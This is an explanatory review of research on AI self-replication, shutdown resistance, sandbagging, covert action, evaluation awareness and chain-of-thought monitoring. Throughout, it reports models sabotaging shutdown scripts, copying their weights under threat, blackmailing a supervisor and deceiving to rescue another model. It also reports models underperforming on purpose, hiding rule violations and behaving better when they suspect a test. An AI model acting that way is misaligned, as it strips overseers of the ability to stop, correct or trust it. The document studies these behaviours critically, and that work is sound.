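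*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that the danger is greater, because shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. Evolution would then make matters worse, it argues, as the copies best at hiding or earning money replaced the rest. The claim about servers is too strong, because the population still shrinks if responders remove copies faster than new ones appear. Evolution also needs differences that copies inherit, and exact copies of the same weights have none. Such differences could arise if agents rewrote their instructions, changed their harnesses or retrained their weights, and passed these changes on. The varied set-ups that Air and colleagues saw came from agents solving the same problem in different ways, and nothing suggests that these set-ups made later copies better at surviving.

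Developers have given replication less weight in their own rules even as models have become much better at the test tasks. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links a model's abilities to the safeguards it requires, at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint that did not by itself require stricter safeguards, and in 2026 it removed replication from the policy's thresholds altogether. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

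### Copying without being told to

Tests in which a model is told to copy itself cannot show whether it would do so on its own initiative. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously, even though their success rate on its replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60%.

In experiments, researchers have provoked models into trying to copy themselves. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then exfiltrated its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without those documents. Pan and colleagues gave agents an unrelated task in an environment that revealed a plan to shut them down, and in some trials the agent copied itself elsewhere to finish the task. Both experiments show that a model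 can respond to a threat to its future by copying itself. Neither measures how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the circumstances to make copying likely.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) uses a more ordinary setting, in which an agent has to keep an online service running. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under this kind of pressure. But starting another copy of an overloaded service is a normal part of the job, so an agent that does it may only be carrying out its assigned task.

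The experiment is more informative when the researchers limit the resources an agent may use. Under such a limit, OpenAI's o4-mini still replicated in 20% of runs. This rose to 30% when the researchers added a threat that the model would be shut down if it failed the task, while the Claude models kept to the limit under the same threat. Load balancing does not explain this modest rise, since only the threat differed between the two cases.

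*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* adds a scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting down services to free up resources. An agent that starts a replacement each time could be trying to preserve itself, or it could be following its instructions to keep the service available. To tell these apart, testers would have to explicitly forbid replacements and run the test with services that do not include the agent's own model.

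## Resistance to shutdown

*Shutdown resistance* is behaviour that prevents or delays a system's shutdown. Experiments on it raise the same question about motive as the replication tests, but here the agent may prevent a stop command from working even when the command has reached the right machine.

### A maths quiz with a shutdown script

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave each model simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned the model that the computer would shut down. The model could allow the shutdown, or use its access to the computer to change or disable the shutdown script and finish the problems. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, which suggests a true rate of roughly 70% to 86% in this set-up.

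In those runs, the researchers had not told o3 to accept a shutdown. When they added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three models still sabotaged the script in some runs. All three were OpenAI *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed the instruction every time. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without the instruction.

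The same researchers published a larger study of 13 models in 2026, and Thorstad (2026) reports its main figures in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. When the prompt gave no instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the prompt made clear that it should accept shutdown even if that interrupted its task, and fell to 2% only when the prompt gave this instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

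Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with one model out of 13. That fits the 2026 figures, but in the 2025 experiments OpenAI's codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of runs too, even though its instructions told it to allow shutdown with the task unfinished. Schlatter and colleagues also moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, where application developers put their instructions. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize developers' instructions, yet the models disabled the shutdown script more often after the move, and the researchers could not explain why.

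In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model steered a robot dog around a room with a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes changed the code that would have switched the robot off. It prevented shutdown in three of ten trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to show whether the two rates differ. Telling the model to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it in simulation.

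### Why continued operation helps with almost any goal

Researchers predicted resistance to shutdown long before they could test for it. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and Nick Bostrom in 2012, that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals, which is now called *instrumental convergence*. Staying switched on is one such aim. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee would have this aim without valuing its own existence, because it cannot fetch coffee when switched off.

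The simplest version of the argument takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose an agent assigns value *U* to what happens if it keeps running and value *P* to what happens if it is off. If the agent leaves its shutdown button alone, somebody will press it with probability *g*. If the agent interferes, the probability falls to *f*. Interfering therefore changes the expected value by:

(*g* − *f*)(*U* − *P*)

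This is positive whenever *U* is greater than *P*, however small the difference. If *P* is greater, the agent does better by pressing the button itself. Only an agent that is exactly indifferent between running and being off has no reason to touch the button. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version of this result in 2024 from six assumptions about how an agent forms preferences and makes choices.

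Thorstad rejects one of the six, that the agent cares only about the results of its actions and not about whether it has tampered with the button. He compares the agent with his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. In the algebra, the agent places a value *d* on not defying a request, so it interferes only if (*g* − *f*)(*U* − *P*) is greater than *d*. A request to stop also suggests that carrying on would have bad results, which should lower *U* for an agent that cares about them.

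Palisade's results fit this picture if its explicit instruction raised *d*. For GPT-5, *d* was then large enough to outweigh finishing a maths quiz. The same *d* might not be large enough for a more important task, because the gain from interfering grows with *U* − *P*. Thornley also argues that it would be hard to train an agent to have a dependable aversion to tampering.

Soares and colleagues named the desired property *corrigibility* in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. The maths quiz tests only whether a model tolerates being turned off. A model that noticed the shutdown script was faulty and said nothing would pass the quiz without being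 corrigible.

Making an agent corrigible may reduce its performance. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents, which collected coins on a grid, to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In theory, this removes the incentive to resist shutdown. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for whatever length of run they had. Thorstad objects that they still lose coins overall. If an agent can collect more by extending its run from two moves to five, an indifferent one will do so only about half the time. He thinks it is unclear whether the danger of shutdown resistance justifies this loss.

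### Survival, habit or confusion

The resistance to shutdown that Palisade observed has three main possible explanations. The models may have a drive to survive. They may have a habit of finishing tasks, learned in training that rewards correct answers. Or the instructions may not have made clear which of two orders to follow. Each explanation predicts different results when researchers change the experiment.

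| Explanation | Shutdown comes after the task is finished | The model learns it will never run again | Instructions clearly put shutdown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to survive | Resistance continues | Resistance rises | Some resistance remains |
| Habit of finishing tasks | No resistance | Little change | Resistance falls, but may not disappear |
| Ambiguous instructions | No resistance | Little change | No resistance |

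In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) made all three changes. They built a close copy of Palisade's environment, in which a model runs a command to request each problem, and the third reply warns that the next request will trigger a shutdown. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
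|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No instruction, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, with 500 runs for each test.

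The Google DeepMind researchers scored a run as a failure if Gemini did anything except immediately ask for the next problem, such as saving its results or submitting its answers early. The 7% therefore does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% came from telling Gemini how to comply. In some earlier runs it had done nothing, apparently because it took this to be the way to accept a shutdown, and the researchers scored this as a failure.

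These results are hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true failure rate under the same conditions is probably below 0.3%, even when it expects to be wiped. The researchers accept that there might be a mild preference for survival that clear instructions override. They did not test Grok 4 or codex-mini, the models with the highest reported rates of resistance to an explicit instruction.

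Palisade replied that clearer wording lowered resistance but often did not eliminate it. Palisade also argued that models in the real world will often face conflicting instructions, according to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*. The Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than Google DeepMind's prompts. The two groups disagree less than this exchange suggests, because Palisade's researchers had not claimed that models want to survive and also think that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behaviour.

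"Ambiguous" may be the wrong word for the original instruction, which was worded clearly enough even though the situation was unclear. A reader of the Google DeepMind post compared the instruction with telling someone to take a maths quiz and to let anyone who asks take away their pen. Few people would respond by hiding the pen. One of the researchers answered that an escape room is a better comparison, because a player who hears that taking the key will end the game may assume that getting round this is the puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning gives the escape room comparison some support. In the few runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the instruction, 89% of its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

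A commenter on Palisade's post tested the habit explanation. The prompt presented the quiz as a scored exercise in which, after a shutdown notice, the model earned points only for shutting down. With this wording, o3, codex-mini and two settings of o4-mini between them avoided shutdown in one of 400 runs. Adding a line much like "you will never run again" raised this to four in 400, too small a difference to mean much. o3 never avoided shutdown in either version, and this is the most useful result because the commenter had refined the prompt on o4-mini and codex-mini.

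In Schlatter and colleagues' own experiments, by contrast, warning a model that it would never run again substantially increased resistance in every model they tested. The warning seems to matter when the instructions don't already determine how the model behaves. Even then, the increase is weak evidence of a wish to survive, because the models may have treated the warning as fiction and imitated stories in their training data about machines fighting for their lives.

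Role-playing could also explain results that fit none of the three explanations well. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which seven models were given a task that required shutting down another model. All seven acted to save it, using methods that included deception and disabling the shutdown, although their own survival was not at stake. A drive to survive would not explain this rescue, but it would explain the blackmail in an earlier experiment by Anthropic. In that experiment, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

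### Stop requests in 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in more ordinary work. It inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents partway through programming tasks and tested what each model did next. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. Combining the seven models with 50 tasks or sessions from each source, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption gave 63,000 tests.

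Each model could check a digital signature to see whether a stop request came from its authorised operator. With this check available, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench. A smaller set of tests omitted the check. In a third experiment, the researchers hid a stop request in files and database results that the agent would read while it worked. A stranger could have planted such a request, so the right response was to keep working.

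| Model | Did not stop, check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

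All the figures are from Terminal-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models that most often obeyed ordinary requests to stop, but it also obeyed most of the planted ones (last column). Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests, but when it had no way to check who was asking, it also failed to stop for 23% of the ordinary ones. An operator who wants an agent that always stops when asked therefore has to give it a way to recognise the operator. Otherwise, anyone who can put text in front of the agent will be able to stop it too.

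On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender does not explain every failure. Failures of this kind occurred in fewer than one in 100 SWE-chat tests. In 18.5% of the failures for which the researchers recorded a reason, the model agreed to stop but mistakenly chose the command for postponing.

The timing of failures fits more than one motive. Qwen ignored 21.6% of requests near the start of Terminal-Bench tasks and 2.9% near the end, mainly because it called late requests suspicious less often. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's failures rose from 1.6% near the start to 6.1% near the end. Across the models, claims to have nearly finished became more common towards the end of these tasks.

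Some requests to stop backfired. One warned the agent that it had used 95% of its *token* budget (the amount of text it may process) and told it to stop at once, but Kimi responded that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Without the signature check, this wording had the highest failure rates, 20.6% on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench. The message that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt had the lowest, 0.9% and 3.1%.

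Biyani and colleagues do not list a wish to keep existing as a separate reason, although 8% to 17% of failures fall into a category for other reasons. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what caused its behaviour, and in many cases the model gave no reason. In 385 (77%) of the 502 failures without the signature check, the model neither stopped nor formally refused or postponed. A company that counted only open refusals would miss most of these failures.

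Biyani and colleagues' newer tests measured whether a model agrees to stop, while Palisade's measured whether it disables the mechanism that stops it. Comparing the two sets of rates therefore cannot show that models have become more obedient. The models in the newer tests could not interfere with the shutdown, and an agreement to stop did not establish that the agent's process had ended permanently.

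### Motive and effect

Loss of control depends on whether the stop command works. If an agent keeps running after somebody orders it to stop, the delay matters more to the people responding than what the agent was trying to do. It makes no immediate difference whether the agent misunderstood the order, wanted to finish its work or was trying to survive. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop an agent that had reached the internet from a training environment.

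Existing measures do not capture well whether a shutdown command ends everything an agent started. A model that looks through some files and then allows the shutdown passes Palisade's test but fails Google DeepMind's. One that agrees to stop but has already scheduled a later task passes Biyani and colleagues' test but fails Lu's stricter check. A better indicator would measure how often all of the agent's activity has ended within a set time after the command.

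Testers would need to measure resistance to shutdown twice, once with the shutdown mechanism within the agent's reach and once with it out of reach. In Palisade's quiz, the model could edit the shutdown script. If an agent can defeat only a mechanism within its reach, the operator can solve the immediate problem by switching off the machine from elsewhere. If it can also defeat an external mechanism, the operator has lost a safeguard that did not depend on the agent's cooperation.

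Knowing why an agent resists shutdown helps predict what it will do in untested situations. If confusion causes the resistance, clearer instructions should prevent it. If the cause is a habit of finishing tasks, resistance should be most common when an agent has unfinished work, and it may extend to other obstacles, such as a spending limit. A drive to survive would be harder to contain. It could lead an agent to resist replacement even when it has no task, or to copy itself before anyone tries to stop it.

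Discussion of Google DeepMind's results focused on how reassuring the success of clear instructions was. One critic argued that such instructions address only part of the problem. An agent that works out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task can work out the same about losing money or access, and developers cannot forbid in advance every step it might take to avoid those losses. The agent would not need a lasting wish to survive, because it could reach the same conclusion again in each session. One of the researchers replied that a goal people set in a prompt is much less dangerous than one an agent carries from session to session, because people can also state in the prompt that obeying them comes first.

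The reply depends on the agent continuing to rank that instruction above its goal. These experiments show this only for goals in the prompt. Biyani and colleagues suggest running their tests on models deliberately trained to have misaligned goals. If such a model resisted a clear and verified order to stop, better wording would no longer be enough to fix the problem.

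## Evading oversight and recognising tests

A model that is good at evading oversight may score low on a test of evasion, because the skill includes keeping testers from noticing the evasion. This makes evasion harder to measure than self-replication, where a model that is good at copying itself does well on the test.

If an agent conceals something in a fraction *e* of its runs and its supervisors notice a fraction *d* of those cases, the supervisors will record a concealment rate of *e* × *d*. If the recorded rate falls from 10% to 1%, the agent may be concealing things a tenth as often, or its supervisors may be noticing a tenth as large a share of cases. Extra runs only make the estimate of the product more precise. To estimate *d* separately, someone could plant known cases of concealment and count how many the supervisors notice, although planted cases may be easier to spot than a capable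 agent's own.

A system is *scheming* if it covertly pursues goals that differ from its developer's. Such a system conceals its intentions by definition, so a developer could deploy one without knowing it, as Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) points out.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, testers could detect every evasion during testing and still misjudge how often the model evades oversight in ordinary use.

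### What testers can observe

The simplest form of evasion is hiding an action. Testers can detect it by comparing an agent's report with an independent log. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports its tests of the model, describes a case. An earlier version of the model accidentally saw the answer to a problem in records it had been told not to read. It did not disclose this, and it made its answer look less certain than it was to avoid suspicion. Anthropic reports that earlier versions broke a rule and tried to conceal it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, and that it found no clear case in the final version. Both findings depend on how much the company's monitoring catches.

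An agent can also weaken oversight without trying to conceal anything. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that turned off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as applying to the alerts.

Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is harder to observe because a poor score usually means that a model lacks the skill. Testers need to compare the same model's scores under two conditions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and warned it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform.

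A model may also behave well only when it believes someone is watching. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports an experiment in which ten models faced everyday dilemmas under a rule that required them to set aside a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when told that people might monitor their answers than when told that nobody would. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. The models also faced the dilemmas without the rule, to show what each would choose anyway. Little was at stake in these dilemmas, so the gaps are weak evidence of how the models would treat an important safety rule.

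### Training models not to act covertly

*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, September 2025) presents the main results of a joint study with Apollo Research on whether training can reduce covert behaviour. The researchers used *covert actions*, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task, as a proxy for scheming. An agent that deliberately leaves a failed check out of its report meets this definition even if it has no hidden goal, so the rates below do not measure how often models have hidden goals.

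The researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report any violations. If it cannot comply, it must refuse and refer the problem to people. Other researchers independently built 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments in total, to test whether the training carried over to new situations.

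| What the researchers counted | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% | About 33-fold |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29-fold |
| Deception in conversations typical of real use | 31.4% | 14.2% | About 2-fold |

OpenAI warns against comparing the last row directly with the others, because it comes from a different method. Rare but serious failures remained after training.

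The training also made the models more aware of being in a test, which makes the table harder to interpret. To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited o3's written reasoning partway through a task and let it continue. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Believing that it was in a test therefore made o3 less likely to act covertly.

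This effect alone is too small to explain the table. Removing the awareness slightly less than doubled o3's rate, whereas training cut it by a factor of about 33. Awareness could account for most of the reduction only if it influenced the model much more after training than before. This is possible because a model that has learned rules against covert action may apply them most strictly when it detects signs that they are being tested. The smaller reduction in realistic conversations is consistent with this, but it might also mean that everyday deception, such as claiming to have fixed a user's code, is harder to train away. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the improvement may partly reflect adapted "test behavior". OpenAI says it does not fully understand the difference.

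OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness also rose during ordinary capabilities training, which did not include training against scheming. That rise cannot explain the reductions in the table, since it came from different training, but it suggests that developers will get more evaluation-aware models without trying to. Wiblin, summarising an interview about the study, compares this to a hedge fund that sends its traders to compliance workshops but promotes them for profits, so they learn to recognise the compliance tests and hide their violations.

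### How often newer models recognise tests

A model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so. Anthropic looked for signs of this in Mythos Preview's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A tool called an activation verbaliser turned these numbers into short English descriptions, and Anthropic checked whether the descriptions mentioned a test.

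In about 29% of the conversations in its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found evidence that the model considered the possibility of a test without writing this down. The share depends heavily on the unit counted. Only 7.6% of the model's individual turns showed such awareness, while 83.0% showed none and the rest were ambiguous. Most full investigations showed some, partly because an investigation usually contains several conversations and partly because some ended with a debriefing that openly discussed evaluation.

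Apollo Research reports rates of 6.5% for awareness that the model did not put in writing and 0.8% for awareness that it did, so someone who read only the model's text would have missed nearly nine in ten cases.

The verbaliser rarely detected test awareness in ordinary programming work. When Anthropic applied it to 465 transcripts of its own staff using the model for programming, it found such awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. However, programming is usually less dramatic than the test scenarios, and Anthropic accepts that the rate could be higher in real work with higher stakes.

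Awareness of being tested was especially common in scenarios about shutdown, high-stakes autonomy and the discovery of wrongdoing. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) observe in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that these situations are the most relevant to loss of control, and argue that the 29% rate makes test results a weaker basis for policy. Anthropic considers the rate low enough that the tests, combined with other evidence, give it a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model. It also saw no obvious difference in the model's scores on those scenarios. The rate can't settle this disagreement because it measures only how often the model suspected a test, not how the suspicion affected its behaviour.

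*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from near-zero evaluation awareness to close to the level of American ones within a few months. In the system card for its later model Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for comparing how reliably models recognise tests and how easy each test is to recognise. The second measurement may be more useful to testers, because they can replace tests that models easily recognise.

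### Better behaviour or worse

The most obvious danger is that a model will look safer in tests than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small example from November 2026. In an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark. The rates for the previous version, Fable 5.1, were 57% and 53%. Across a wider set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next most honest model. But on an ordinary programming task, it exploited flaws in the scoring system. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

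OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite effect in a study published the same month. They compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming sessions. According to Infobae, all six did so less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models also mentioned being evaluated more often in the test, in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of those from real sessions.

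The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test measured. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in the material. A model expecting planted instructions might mistake a genuine warning for a trick and ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

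*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) similarly argues that testers should report the different ways models describe a test, because these affect behaviour differently, and that reducing total awareness is not a reliable target. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that a safety claim can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness the researchers measured. A developer therefore cannot correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount for awareness, because even the direction of the error varies.

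### Reasoning that people can no longer rely on reading

The joint study relied on the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write before they answer, to judge whether an omission was deliberate and whether a model had recognised the test. OpenAI warned in 2025 that the field was unprepared for models that recognise tests and reason in ways people cannot read.

A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The system card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", as quoted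 in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

These results mostly concern capability. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they do not show that Astra does so unasked. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and its other tests suggest that Astra stays within its authorised limits better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is reassuring only if the flags do not depend much on the written reasoning, because a monitor that reads the reasoning would also raise fewer flags if Astra had stopped writing down incriminating things.

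OpenAI's critics are more worried about what other companies will do. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer architecture, and that several safety experts feared this would set a precedent and eventually lead to models whose reasoning people cannot read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

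### What the chimpanzees could not do

In a critique published in July 2025, two months before the joint study, Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute question whether research on scheming supports its claims. They compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers treated such moments as evidence of language, but did not work out how often they would occur by chance. Another chimpanzee, Nim, produced a famous 16-sign "sentence" that was mostly a repeated request for an orange. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

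Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming also relies too much on anecdotes. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and lied to get help with a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who retell the story usually omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. A single case may also be a fluke. A tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a record of many calls can show which.

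They also find that many experiments lack the comparison needed to rule out a more ordinary explanation. In one study of sandbagging, researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did, which is equally good evidence that models follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, researchers defined hacks to include unexpected moves, which could simply have been bad moves. Models make random errors, so occasional imperfect behaviour does not show that a model has bad intentions.

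The critics argue that the framing of an experiment often makes the result sound worse than it is. A model told both to finish its task no matter what and to shut down, as in some shutdown tests, may behave inconsistently. So might a model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better, and nobody would consider that dangerous. Researchers could run both versions and compare the results. They could also define in advance what would count as scheming, which Summerfield and colleagues say the field has not done.

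Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to words such as "knows", "pretends" and "wants". When researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether they came from tests, the models answered correctly more often than chance. Summerfield and colleagues consider it a mistake to conclude that the models know when they are being tested themselves. An image classifier can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Similarly, playing a gangster convincingly does not show that an actor wants to hurt anyone.

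Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously. They praise an Anthropic experiment that compared two nearly identical situations, only one of which gave the model reason to expect retraining.

### How well evaluators have answered

The joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research addresses much of the complaint that the evidence is anecdotal and lacks controls. It reports rates across many environments, and its editing experiment changes one factor while holding the rest of the task constant. That experiment also weakens the comparison with the image classifier, because o3 acted differently in a test depending on whether its reasoning described the task as a test, whereas the classifier's label for a photograph does not change how its computer behaves. Whether o3 "knows" it is being tested makes little difference to how far someone should trust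 the score.

The objection to loose definitions still applies. A covert action must be "deliberate", and researchers judge that largely from the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the behaviour. Apollo Research treats the reasoning as one indicator that deception is deliberate. Summerfield and colleagues accept that it is suggestive but warn against reading it literally. OpenAI's announcement also describes scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda, which is a much stronger claim than the covert actions support.

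Evaluators can justify using single cases when their aim is narrower. A company that wants its system card to list every known way a model breaks the rules needs only one clear example of each. But one example is not enough for an indicator of loss of control, which has to show whether the behaviour is becoming more common.

Some researchers argue that the possible harm is so great that weaker evidence should suffice. Summerfield and colleagues reply that people should not judge evidence by how much they fear the conclusion. Both can be right if deciding whether to act is separate from deciding what the evidence shows. A government can reasonably prepare for something it considers 5% likely, even if scientists have not established it.

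### Access to a model's internals

Most outside evaluators have *black-box* access, meaning they can send text to a model and read its output. *White-box* access lets them examine or change what happens inside the model. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued for white-box access because evaluators should understand why a model behaves as it does. In May 2026, Apollo Research and the auditing organisation AVERI made a more specific argument based on evaluation awareness. Outsiders with black-box access could not have edited o3's reasoning or found Mythos Preview's unwritten awareness of being tested.

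Apollo Research asks for the raw chain of thought, the activations, permission to train the model further, and versions of the model with fewer safety restrictions. It also wants outside evaluators to have the same access a company's own evaluators rely on, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. Companies are legitimately concerned about trade secrets and theft, and Apollo Research proposes isolated testing facilities to address this.

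Anthropic's tests of an early version of Mythos Preview show what such access makes possible. The company used a method called *steering*, which works as follows:

1. Researchers write pairs of similar prompts, with an agent recognising a test in only one of each pair.
2. They record the model's activations on both prompts and subtract one set from the other. The difference gives a direction associated with test awareness.
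3. While the model takes a behavioural test, they push its activations the opposite way.
4. They repeat the test using directions from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, to see what pushing does by itself.

Anthropic did this for test awareness and two related concepts. The model then wrote about tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by helping with misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and even with steering the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it. Awareness had therefore improved the model's scores somewhat, but this experiment did not reveal much worse behaviour. The unrelated directions are the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for.

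The method may have left some awareness in place, because Anthropic could push the activations by only about a tenth of their typical size before the model's output began to break down. A detector built by the same subtraction agreed only weakly with the verbaliser about which turns showed awareness, so at least one of the two is often wrong. The verbaliser's phrases, such as "avoid suspicion", can also make a pattern of activations sound more like a human motive than the evidence warrants.

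Evaluators with white-box access can therefore find that a model represents a situation as a test even when it does not write this, and that suppressing the representation changes its behaviour, but not why the model behaves as it does. A clean result also does not prove that nothing is hidden. Apollo Research expects activations to be harder to disguise through training than text. That is plausible, but developers could lose this advantage if they trained models against the same detectors that they later use to check them. Apollo Research also says that evaluators with only black-box access must assume that awareness of being tested is always present and materially affects the results. This is a sensible precaution, but it goes further than Anthropic's mixed results support. Apollo Research also conducts such evaluations and would benefit from the access it recommends.

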